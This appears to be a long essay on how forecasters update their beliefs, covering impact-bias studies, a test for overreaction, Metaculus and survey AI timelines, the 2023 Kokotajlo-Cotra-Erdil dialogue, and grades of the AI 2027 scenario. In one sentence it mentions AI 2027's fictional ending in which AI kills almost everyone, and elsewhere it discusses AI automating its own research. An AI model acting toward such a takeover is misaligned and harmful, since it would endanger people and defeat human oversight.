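Linda Levine and three colleagues argued in 2012 that the usual method exaggerates the impact bias. Researchers ask people to imagine an event and predict how they will feel "in general" some time later, but many people take this to mean how they will feel when they are thinking about the event. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine's group had left out studies that contradicted them and misclassified others.

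Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) answered with a new experiment in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. People read a summary of an article about a child's death and predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article. Their predictions averaged 4.9 on a nine-point scale. Other people read the article, and those who rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.3, which was not significantly different. Those who first answered a few questions about things like the quality of the writing averaged 3.4, and those who first watched a neutral two-minute video averaged 2.9. So the predictions were fairly accurate for the moment just after reading but too high for a few minutes later.

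People also predict their feelings on ordinary days reasonably well. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, followed 209 adults for a week. Participants overestimated how positive they would feel the next day by only two or three points on a 100-point scale. Their predictions for the whole week were less accurate. The average forecast for negative feelings was 40, but at the end of the week people remembered an average of 32, and the ratings they had given during each day averaged 24.

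A forecaster who says that a new AI model would terrify her may therefore be right about the day she first uses it but wrong about the following month. None of these studies asked for probabilities, though, and her credence need not fade when her fear does. Dialysis patients get used to their treatment without believing they are healthy. The research gives a forecaster more reason to distrust a credence she guessed by imagining her fear than one she worked out from what the evidence would show.

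### A test for changing one's mind too much

Few forecasters record their planned reactions, but many record their probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin devised a test that needs nothing else. It uses the result that a good reasoner's squared changes in credence should, on average, equal the fall in her uncertainty. Suppose her credence starts at p₀ and ends at pₙ after n changes. Then

movement: M = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + … + (pₙ − pₙ₋₁)²

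fall in uncertainty: R = p₀(1 − p₀) − pₙ(1 − pₙ)

and for a good reasoner E[M] = E[R]. This holds over any period, so the test also works for questions that are still open. In any one case M and R can differ a lot, so a researcher averages them over many forecasts. If M is larger than R on average, people are changing their minds more than they are learning.

Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, reads a report that is right 60% of the time, and then learns the truth. After reading the report, she should move to 60% or 40%, depending on what it says. Either way, her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero by the time she learns the truth.

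| Her credence after the report | Expected movement from the report | Expected movement from the truth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% or 45% (too cautious) | 0.0025 | 0.2425 | 0.245 |
| 60% or 40% (correct) | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 80% or 20% (overreaction) | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

If she overreacts, she often has to move back, so her total is 48% too high. If she moves only half as far as she should, her total is just 2% too low. In this example, the test would easily detect the overreaction but would need a lot of data to detect the underreaction.

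Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who had forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their probabilities moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Random reporting error could explain this only if it was implausibly large, about 13 percentage points for a credence of 50%. Each person's excess movement was also fairly stable over time. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between the first and second halves of the year was 0.71.

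By comparison, prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much, after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. The algorithmic estimates of each team's chances on the baseball site Fangraphs moved about 7% too little.

This test can find errors that a check of calibration misses. For example, a forecaster might forget everything except the latest piece of news but interpret that correctly. She would be well calibrated, since events to which she gives 80% would happen 80% of the time, but her credence would keep swinging back and forth. Lewis proposes checking calibration to look for slow updating, but this would not reveal her problem.

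### Whether Metaculus updates too slowly

The geopolitical forecasters changed their forecasts too much, but people often say that forecasts on the platform Metaculus change too little. The blogger Scott Alexander noticed that one of its wartime forecasts had fallen almost every day, and he asked whether the crowd was slow to update on news. If it is, a forecast that falls today should be more likely to fall again tomorrow.

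*Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* checks about 1,000 yes-or-no questions for slow updating, which would make successive changes in a forecast tend to go in the same direction. Overall, forecasts that rose one day tended to fall the next. The likely cause is noise, because the effect was strongest on questions with few predictions. The most popular questions showed slight momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next day's, but it disappeared over two days.

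These results count against the idea that the Metaculus crowd takes several days to absorb news. They are much less informative about AI timelines, where forecasters are suspected of having spent years absorbing the same lesson. A forecaster who reacts to every new model within hours, but always by half as much as she should, could pass a test that compares one day with the next.

### How expected dates for advanced AI have moved

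In 2016, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) compares the 352 replies with those from a second survey in 2022. The median date moved only slightly, from 2061 to the late 2050s. AI Impacts asked again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the median was 2047.

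The wording of the survey question changed researchers' forecasts more than six years of progress did. In 2016, researchers asked when machines could take over every occupation gave a median date of 2138, 77 years later than the answer to a differently worded question that AI Impacts regarded as equivalent.

Both surveys also included a list of specific achievements, such as writing a high-school history essay. By Alexander's count, six of the dates forecast in 2016 had proved too early by mid-2023 and six too late, so the errors showed no clear bias. In 2022, AI Impacts put the same list to a new sample of researchers, and nine of the achievements came earlier than the median forecast and none later. Some had already happened when the survey went out. ChatGPT achieved five more within about three months, though the researchers had expected each to take between four and ten years.

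Alexander suspects that many experts give an answer that sounds reasonable, such as "about six years", regardless of the year. If they had done only that, every date would have moved six years later between the surveys, and if they had kept to their forecasts, no date would have moved. The date for the median item moved three years later. But only about 6% of the people in the 2022 survey had also answered in 2016, so the comparison is weak evidence of how individuals changed their minds.

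Dates on Metaculus have moved much further. The site's easier question on general AI requires a system that can pass a Turing test, do well on the maths section of the SAT and learn a video game, among other things. The forecast began at 2055 in 2020 and fell to 2033 after the release of GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years for no clear reason, before falling steeply in April 2022 to around the end of the decade.

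The most likely trigger for the April 2022 fall was a paper on Google's language model PaLM, which showed that larger models were still improving as expected. One forecaster defended the change by saying, "Even though these results were predictable, they still remove uncertainty." This is true, but it can justify only a limited change. If someone had been 80% sure that the trend would continue, seeing it continue could multiply her probability of general AI by any given year by at most 1.25. ChatGPT and GPT-4, which surprised the public far more, hardly moved the forecast.

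Kokotajlo, who worked at OpenAI at the time, told Alexander that part of the explanation is that people often change their forecasts around the time of a dramatic event because it prompts them to reconsider. He had not updated his own forecast on the question for two years when he returned to it that spring. Changes like his can closely follow the news without being a response to it.

The most recent crowd forecasts put the median date for general AI (AGI) in 2029. On 26 June 2026, AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, which draws on Metaculus and Manifold, gave a 32% chance of AGI before 2028, 55% before 2030 and 72% before 2035. These figures come from separate questions and aren't fully consistent. The chance of AGI before 2039 was 80%, but the chance before 2040 was 78%, which is impossible if both questions mean the same thing by AGI.

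*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* discusses a similar puzzle. The Metaculus dates for "weakly general" AI and for a more demanding general AI were once 57 months apart, but a question about the length of that gap had a median of only 26 months. The questions may have drawn different forecasters or used different definitions. But even for one person with consistent beliefs, the median gap need not equal the difference between the two median dates.

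Experts still expect later dates than these crowds do. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a median date of 2050, about two decades later than the AI Digest figures imply, though part of the difference comes from how the institute worded its question.

### What a long run in one direction can show

Most of these forecasts have moved towards earlier dates, even though a median date tends to drift later when nothing happens. This looks like underreaction, because forecasters who update only half as much as they should on each piece of evidence will have to keep revising in the same direction as more comes in.

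Good forecasters could also produce the same history if events they thought unlikely happened. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 gave general AI a 15% chance of arriving before 2030 and now gives it 55%. If she reasons well, the chance that her credence would ever reach 55% was at most 15/55, or 27%. That limit is slightly above the chance of a coin landing heads twice in a row, so her change of mind is only weak evidence that she was reasoning badly.

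More questions would help if they were independent. Ten unrelated forecasts that all rose from 15% to 55% would be very strong evidence of a problem, since a good reasoner would have at most about a one in 440,000 chance of this. But questions about AI are related. If progress in language models is faster than expected, forecasts about essays, coding, mathematics and general AI will all move together. In the extreme case where one hidden fact about the pace of progress settles all ten, the chance is 27% again.

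The same problem affects AI Impacts' list of achievements, because ChatGPT accounted for five of the nine that came early. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon, which would be strong evidence of poor forecasting if they were separate events. The achievements that had already happened when the researchers answered are better evidence, because bad luck can't explain why someone would predict a past event for the future.

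Augenblick and Rabin's test can't settle the matter using the Metaculus dates either, because it works only on probabilities. Someone would have to regularly record the estimated chance of AGI by particular years over a long period. Even then, the record would cover a single history of AI, so a ratio above or below 1 would be hard to interpret. A forecaster who wants to know whether she underreacts would learn more from her record on many unrelated questions, as long as she reacts to AI news much as she does to other news.

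### The releases of GPT-5 and GPT-6

In 2023, Carlsmith asked people to imagine how they would react to GPT-5 and GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 in 2026, but there is too little data to show whether people's risk estimates changed as they had expected. No published survey seems to have asked the same people for a risk estimate shortly before and shortly after either release, or compared the answers with reactions they had written down beforehand.

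AI Impacts' surveys come closest to a repeated measure of risk, but they predate both models. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median researcher gave a 5% chance that the long-run outcome of advanced AI would be extremely bad, with human extinction as the example. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, and the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved about a decade earlier, but the median risk stayed the same. The researchers may have taken the new models as evidence more about speed than about danger. But 5% is a convenient number for anyone who thinks a risk is small but real, and the respondents were mostly different people in each survey.

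The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 risk survey came after GPT-5, and its questions were better suited to testing whether forecasters update as they said they would. The median expert's estimates, 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid, are stated reactions. The institute could test them by asking the same experts again in 2030, when they will know which scenario was closer to what happened. It would have to compare each expert's new answers with their earlier ones, because the median can change when different people answer, or stay the same when individuals change their minds in opposite directions.

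A release is also a poor event for such a test. By 2023 few people doubted that OpenAI would eventually call some model GPT-6, so the name alone could hardly change a good reasoner's estimate. The model's abilities were much less certain, and a forecaster would have needed to write down particular ones. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have made a better test. In June 2026, AI Digest listed a 23% chance that Anthropic would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by December. For someone who agreed with that figure, seeing it happen could reasonably have raised a risk estimate by a factor of up to 4.3. Recording people's estimates and planned reactions in the summer, then surveying the same people a few weeks after the proof, would have shown how much their estimates changed.

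## Three forecasters and a six-stage scenario

In November 2023, three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on AI timelines wrote down how they would react to future evidence, in numbers. Most of the dates they had in mind have now passed. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, had invited them to a three-hour written dialogue, which he published as *AI Timelines*. Kokotajlo was working at OpenAI, Ajeya Cotra at Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil at the research group Epoch AI. Habryka asked when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

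### Why their medians differed

Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model, which estimates how much computation a company would need to train a transformative AI and when companies will be able to afford it. Kokotajlo's estimate of the requirement was a few orders of magnitude lower than Cotra's. The difference mattered a lot because AI companies could still grow their training runs quickly by buying more existing chips. Cotra expected runs costing tens of billions of dollars within three or four years, and gave a 25% chance that AI could replace remote workers by then. After that, she thought, progress would slow because companies would have to build new data centres and chip factories. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that AI could replace remote workers before that slowdown.

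Cotra remarked that a disagreement between 25% and 50% amounts to one bit of evidence, which is easy to find somewhere and hard to argue about. (In odds it is a factor of 3, or about 1.6 bits.)

They also disagreed about delays. Cotra had expected in 2021 the sort of AI products that only arrived in 2023, and she blamed the delay on the tedious work of making a system useful. Kokotajlo admitted he had underestimated this work too, but would add about three years for it. Erdil thought the allowance for delays should be proportional to the length of the forecast. Kokotajlo replied that people are too optimistic when they imagine a series of steps, but that nobody halves the slope of a well-measured trend to correct for that optimism.

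Erdil thought there was a 50% chance that, 30 years later, the computation model would look as though it had captured most of what mattered. If the model was right, he roughly agreed with Cotra. If it was missing something important, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected it much later. He gave a one in three chance that replacing remote workers would take more than 75 years, and one in five that it would take more than 175. His 40-year median therefore combines two very different views, and he said he could justify it only as the betting odds he would accept.

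Erdil and Cotra both doubted that AI would soon learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as people do. Human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also run companies. Cotra expected the first AI able to replace an engineer to be more like a grizzly bear, which has an instinct for catching salmon. Training would make the AI superb at coding, but it would be awkward at other things.

Cotra asked Erdil to imagine that in 2025 an AI trained on other kinds of video game became decent at a first-person shooter after about an hour of play. Erdil said he would probably move substantially towards her view. Cotra would have moved towards Kokotajlo's, but Kokotajlo didn't think his own forecast depended on this ability. Neither Cotra nor Erdil put a number on how far they would move.

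### The six stages

Towards the end, Kokotajlo quickly wrote a six-stage scenario. He asked what credence each forecaster would have in "AGI by 2027" if they saw the scenario come true up to each stage. He later explained that the scenario was a thought experiment and ran about a year ahead of what he expected.

| Stage | Date in the scenario | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
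| Start | November 2023 | | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | January–March 2024 | A better model than GPT-4 reads screenshots and produces keystrokes, mouse clicks and images | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2 | July–September 2024 | Its makers train it as a general assistant that works in the background, and people rave about it | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | January–March 2025 | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
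| 4 | July–September 2025 | Many millions of people treat the AI as a co-worker, and researchers at leading labs reportedly get about twice as much done | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | January–March 2026 | The next version heavily automates AI research inside its own company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6 | July–September 2026 | Superintelligent AGI | 100% | 100% | 100% |

People who start so far apart are hard to compare using percentages. Dividing each person's odds after a stage by their odds before it gives the likelihood ratio their answers imply.

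| Step | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start to stage 1 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Stage 1 to 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Stage 2 to 3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Stage 3 to 4 | 3.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Start to stage 4, combined | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| Stage 4 to 5 | 2 | 2 | 44 |

The three forecasters would have updated by similar amounts on the evidence up to stage 4. Although Erdil's median was ten times as far away as Kokotajlo's, he would have multiplied his odds by 7, and Kokotajlo would have multiplied his by 9. Their forecasts would have moved further apart by stage 4, with Kokotajlo's odds going from 16 to 21 times Erdil's and the gap between their probabilities growing from 44 to 60 percentage points.

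Almost all of the disagreement is about what follows stage 4. Someone who is 90% sure of AGI by 2027 after stage 4 must expect something like stage 5 to come soon. Erdil would have put AGI by 2027 at 30% after stage 4 and 95% after stage 5, so he could give stage 5 at most a 30/95 chance, or 32%. Kokotajlo thought that assistants this useful would soon automate AI research. Erdil expected them to be valuable products that kept failing in odd ways.

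Cotra's updates are more even. She explained that the whole scenario seemed plausible to her, and that at each stage she was mainly unsure whether AI would need more computation or more tedious work than Kokotajlo had allowed for.

These were quick answers, and Kokotajlo called his own a first pass. Small changes to them would alter the ratios. Erdil's combined factor up to stage 4 would be 10 if he had started at 4% and 5 if he had started at 8%, so the differences between 7, 9 and 12 mean very little. His factor of 44 is more robust, because it would still be 21 if he had said 90% at stage 5.

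### One phrase in stage 5

Erdil's jump surprised Cotra. She thought someone with timelines of several decades should still expect AGI to take perhaps ten more years after AI began speeding up research. Erdil answered that his jump depended entirely on the statement that the AI was "basically doing all the work by itself". He had taken this to mean the work of running an AI lab, and he found it hard to imagine an AI that could do that without already being AGI.

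Cotra had read the same words more narrowly, to mean that the AI did the research and engineering while people managed it as they would manage staff. Erdil said that on that reading he would be far below 95%, and might move up only slightly from his 30%, or not at all.

The ratio of 44 therefore depends on how one phrase is interpreted, and it falls to about 1 under the other interpretation. In Erdil's reading, stage 5 is barely evidence about AGI because it nearly describes AGI itself. In Cotra's reading, the three forecasters' estimates at stage 5 would have been 95%, 87% and roughly 30%, which leaves Erdil even further from the other two than at stage 4. They found the misunderstanding only because Cotra asked about a number that looked wrong to her.

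Kokotajlo and Erdil later came up with a more precise question over dinner. Kokotajlo is a philosopher who doesn't write code, but he has many ideas for machine-learning experiments. They asked when AI assistants would be able to build and debug most of these experiments, leaving him to design them and interpret the results. Kokotajlo expected this within four years; by his account, Erdil thought it probably wouldn't happen within fifteen. The question works as a crux because it concerns one user and one kind of work, and the two men gave it very different probabilities. The coding agents of 2026 suggest that Kokotajlo was right.

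### What happened at each stage

During the dialogue, Erdil predicted that the stages would be too vague for anyone to say later whether they had happened. In 2026 he said this forecast had done better than many of his others.

The Stage 1 developments came late and not all at once. Companies released better models than GPT-4 during 2024, but Anthropic's first model that could operate a computer from screenshots did not come out until October. In a comment under the dialogue in early 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, judged the scenario substantially more bullish than what had happened in 2024, though not by a huge amount.

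The date of stage 2 depends on how many people have to rave about an agent. One commenter put it in the spring of 2025, when OpenAI's o3 model appeared, about nine months later than in the scenario. The commenter dated stage 3 to the end of 2025, when AI could write code that seemed safe to use without checking all of it.

That date for stage 3 isn't based on the only concrete test in the stage's description, which is playing games. During the dialogue, Cotra asked how similar the games would be to those in the model's training, since this should matter a lot to someone with Erdil's views. Erdil had assumed they would be mostly similar. Kokotajlo didn't specify this in the description, so an AI could pass the test without showing the ability Erdil cared about.

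Stage 3 also has a large new model arriving in early 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports steadier progress. The length of software tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the historical 210 days, but there were no very large jumps.

Stage 4 makes several claims, which have not all come true at the same time. Coding agents became far more useful and popular in early 2026, as the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* notes, a few months later than in the scenario. Assistants that handle shopping and other errands took longer. *AI #188*, a weekly news post from autumn 2026, covers the launch of Dots, OpenAI's always-on personal agent, and *AI #196*, from late November, describes a rapid rise in purchases by agents. In the scenario, labs also keep their best model to themselves, and labs now have stronger models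 than the ones they sell.

Its claim about continual training fits less well. Kokotajlo conceded in 2026 that companies were retraining their models about once a month, without true continual learning. Another commenter doubted that customer data caused much of the improvement. Kokotajlo first placed the world at roughly stage 4, then said between stages 3 and 4 might be fairer.

The best evidence on stage 5 is a METR report of 5 November 2026. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders have to take much of this on trust.

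This may be "heavily automating" research, but it is not "doing all the work by itself". *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of reactions to the report, explains that companies still need human researchers for their better ideas and better judgement about which experiments to run.

Other evidence suggests that progress on real work is slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in everyday research than on benchmarks. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models completed with 80% success in real use grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend. The article uses little or no data from Anthropic, which had published less, so it doesn't directly contradict METR's finding. Either way, stage 6 has not happened, nor has stage 5 as Erdil understood it.

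The commenter who dated the earlier stages suggested multiplying every interval in the scenario by 1.7. Stage 4 would then fall in the last quarter of 2026, which is about right for the personal assistants. Stage 5 would come around September 2027, and stage 6 in the summer of 2028.

### Erdil's median world

Erdil also described the future he considered most typical, in which companies would keep scaling up for five to ten years until they ran short of chips and other supplies. In five years, AI might win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In ten years, individual labs might each earn about $30 billion a year, and the AI industry would be valuable without transforming the economy, much like today's technology industry.

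Events have moved much faster than this. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, 20 months after the dialogue, and Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis 16 months after that. Greenblatt pointed out in early 2025 that OpenAI had made $4 billion in 2024 and that AI companies' revenue was roughly tripling each year. At that rate, OpenAI's revenue would reach about $30 billion in 2026, three years after the dialogue instead of ten. The accounts for 2026 are not complete yet, but Erdil had already cited revenue as an important reason for changing his mind.

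His doubts about reliability have held up better. He expected AI to lose track of long tasks and to be poor at judging which research directions were promising, and human researchers are still better at choosing them. He also expected AI in 2030 to be unable to manage an AI lab, which nobody can check yet.

### How the three changed their minds

Around the time of the dialogue, Cotra began funding new benchmarks for AI agents, with tasks that take experts 15 minutes to a few hours. She expected agents to be halfway to mastering them by the end of 2024 and to master them during 2026. In an early 2025 comment under *AI Timelines*, she wrote that agents were on course to do so within 12 to 18 months of the start, about twice as fast as she had guessed. One reader objected that on one of these benchmarks, which tests hacking, models still failed almost every task that had taken the fastest human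 team more than 40 minutes.

Cotra's timelines had shortened substantially. She now roughly agreed with Greenblatt, who placed himself at the geometric mean of her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's. For the remote-jobs question, that mean would be about 7 years.

She had expected an assistant that could book flights and restaurants to arrive before agents could do hour-long coding tasks, but no good one existed. She wrote that if both had arrived, her timelines would have matched Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo gave their absence almost no weight because he had never expected useful assistants to arrive more than a year or two before superintelligence. This disagreement about evidence is clearer than any in the first four stages of the scenario, and neither of them had listed it beforehand.

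Cotra's later changes went the same way, as the title of *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) suggests. She now works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic report. The day after the report came out, she wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", roughly a doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. She added that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year, but she did not present that as her median.

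Kokotajlo's dates moved later and then earlier again. In early 2025 his median for AGI was still 2027. In April 2026, soon after agents took off, his median for an automated coder was mid-2028, and he expects that milestone before AGI. So his credence in AGI by the end of 2027 must have been below 50%, although he had said it would be 90% at stage 4.

The gap could be justified for two reasons. The stage had come late, which left less time before the deadline and suggested slower progress. It was also less impressive than he had imagined. His 90% was a reaction to a complete stage 4 in the summer of 2025, which he never observed.

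Kokotajlo shortened his timelines sharply after METR's report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. At that point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given this a 50% chance before 2029. The post also estimates that AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In his August model, a speed-up that large by November had a less than 4% chance.

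A surprise of that size can justify a large update, but some of the evidence was available earlier. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. It argues that people who made major updates in November had been wrong beforehand.

Erdil started with the longest timelines and has moved furthest. In early 2025 he cut his median for remote jobs from 40 years away to 30, and that April he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about three decades off. In 2026, another commenter pointed out that if the world had reached stage 4, the three forecasters should have been at 90%, 75% and 30%, but all of them seemed to be lower. Erdil replied that he no longer remembered what he had pictured when he wrote 30%, but he suspected it was something more impressive than what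 had happened.

He checked this by asking how surprised he was. The world of 2026 seemed to him about at the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected in 2023, but he thought a rise from 6% to 30% required one above the 90th. The limit on rising credences supports him, since he could have given stage 4 at most a 20% chance (6/30). He added that his forecasts had been consistently too cautious because he was hedging against the possibility that scaling would stop working.

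Erdil debated Kokotajlo on 27 November 2026 in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. By then Erdil was working at Google DeepMind, and his median for full automation was 2040. He gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed on more than Patel had expected. Their main remaining difference was whether AI that improves its own software can keep accelerating progress without more chips or data. This is close to what divided them between stages 4 and 5.

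Kokotajlo's odds were 16 times Erdil's in 2023 and are now about 4 times, but these ratios aren't comparable because the forecasts are about different events. The 2023 figures are for "AGI by 2027", a term that nobody in the dialogue defined, while the 2026 figures are for an intelligence explosion before 2029. It was also unclear whether "by 2027" included 2027 itself. Kokotajlo presumably meant to include it, since he gave 50% and his median was 2027, in which case the question is still open.

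Erdil's dates have a similar problem. In 2023 and early 2025 he forecast when 99% of remote jobs would be automated, but in November 2026 he forecast "full automation". If that includes physical work, it should come later than the automation of remote jobs, and he has changed his mind by even more than the difference between the dates. For Kokotajlo, the closest current match to the remote-jobs question is AI that can automate all white-collar work. Lifland and colleagues give this a 35–65% chance before 2028, but that range covers several authors, so we can't tell Kokotajlo's own estimate from it.

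Erdil also told Patel that he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam by the end of 2027. In 2023, seeing an AI quickly learn an unfamiliar kind of game would have moved him towards Cotra's timelines, which then had a median of about 2036. His own median is now 2040, so he has moved most of the way there before seeing such an AI.

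## Writing down dated predictions and grading them

When Erdil tried in 2026 to judge his stated reactions from the 2023 dialogue, he could no longer remember what he had pictured. A detailed written record prevents this. It also makes it harder for a forecaster to convince herself, after something happens, that she expected it all along. If she has written dated predictions for enough intermediate steps, she can tell long before her main forecast comes due whether events are moving faster or slower than she expected.

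### What 2026 Looks Like

Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast is a *scenario forecast*, a detailed account, with dates, of one way the future could go. Four years later, Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that someone who missed the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". Kokotajlo had promised a sequel about 2027 and beyond, but OpenAI hired him a year after he wrote the forecast, and the job limited what he could say in public. After leaving in 2024, he founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel.

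Alexander praised the 2021 forecast more than he graded it. He compared it with events he already knew about, used no scoring rule, and had helped write the sequel. The forecast also got some things wrong. The blog Second Thoughts quotes one of the sequel's authors as acknowledging that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared". A reply there points out that this fear comes from the 2021 forecast, since the sequel shows hardly any AI propaganda by mid-2026.

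### AI 2027

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published the sequel, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025. It follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI speeds up research during 2026, takes over coding early in 2027 and improves itself to superintelligence by the end of that year. The story has two endings, and in one of them the AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The team said that its goal was predictive accuracy, and it included many numbers that readers could check.

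Lifland, one of the authors, explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* how the team chose the scenario's dates. The dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the work began in early 2024. His median had moved later by publication, but shifting the whole story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. The team still regarded 2027 as about the most likely single year, but its members' medians were somewhat later, so they expected the world to run a little behind the scenario. Progress at 90% of the scenario's pace could therefore still be faster than their medians implied.

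Lifland also said that the team didn't simply pick the most likely event at each step. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely version of each month leaves it out, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is 1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three. He thought the team had probably still included too few strange events.

### The grading of February 2026

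*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the first nine months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened. It estimates a "pace of progress" for each numerical prediction. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving at half the predicted speed.

| Measure | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | From 72% to 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
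| Length of coding task that AI completes with 80% success | A path to a superhuman coder in March 2027 | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| How much AI speeds up software research | A growing speed-up | Well behind |

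The second row depends on which curve the grader uses. The graph the team originally published contained an error, and the pace measured against it was only 0.66. The measure in the last row fell behind the prediction partly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. They thought that by the end of the year AI was helping researchers about as much as they had originally assumed for the beginning of the story. Second Thoughts notes that this measure was only 17% of the prediction.

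The AI Futures Project reached its headline figure of roughly 65% by averaging the predictions within each category and then combining the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The project preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, while it is most uncertain about what a given amount of computing power can achieve. That is a sensible reason, but the weighting alone can move the result by almost 20 points.

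Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. As in the story, companies advertised agents that could order food or book travel, few people used them, and coding agents did much better. One error was that the story put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, whereas the leading American companies were at most about two months apart.

Other people had already checked the scenario in autumn 2025, and they disagreed about how far the world was behind it. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) estimated a delay of about one month, because nearly everything dated August had happened by the end of September. Greenblatt, looking at AI's capabilities in October, thought the delay was about four months.

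### From a pace to a date

To turn a pace into a date, a forecaster divides the scenario's interval by the pace:

24 months / 0.65 = 37 months

At 65% of the scenario's pace, an event it sets in April 2027, 24 months after publication, would happen in May 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo applied the same idea to the scenario's "takeoff", the stretch from automated coding to superintelligence that fills 2027. At that pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They also expected growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow, so they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

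The division assumes that every part of the scenario stretches equally, including the acceleration. Suppose that progress in a scenario doubles in speed every six months. After nine months, the world has reached the point that the scenario reached in 5.85 months, so its pace is 65% of the scenario's. The scenario's 24-month milestone could still arrive at very different times, depending on how much the acceleration stretches.

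| What happens to the speed of progress | Arrival of the milestone |
|---|---|
| It doubles every 9.2 months instead of every six | 37 months |
| It starts lower but still doubles every six months | 29 months |
| It never increases | 140 months |

In the scenario, the distance covered after t months is proportional to 2^(t/6) − 1, or 15 units after 24 months. In all three worlds, progress has covered about 0.97 units after nine months. At a constant speed, covering the remaining distance takes more than a decade. If the speed keeps doubling on the original schedule, most of the distance is covered in the last few months, and a slow start delays the finish only slightly. Grading the early, steady part of such a scenario therefore can't show which of these worlds is the real one.

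Even a small early delay makes it unclear how late later milestones will be. Suppose events due after four months took five. A milestone due after 24 months would be one month late if the delay stayed constant, but six months late if it grew in proportion.

### How the authors' timelines changed

In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* lists their reasons. METR had improved its set of test tasks, and new models had continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo now estimated that the length of coding tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and Lifland lowered his estimate to 4.5 months. Kokotajlo had also assumed that an automated coder would need to complete three-year tasks with 80% success. He reduced this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed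 him, not because he had graded a prediction.

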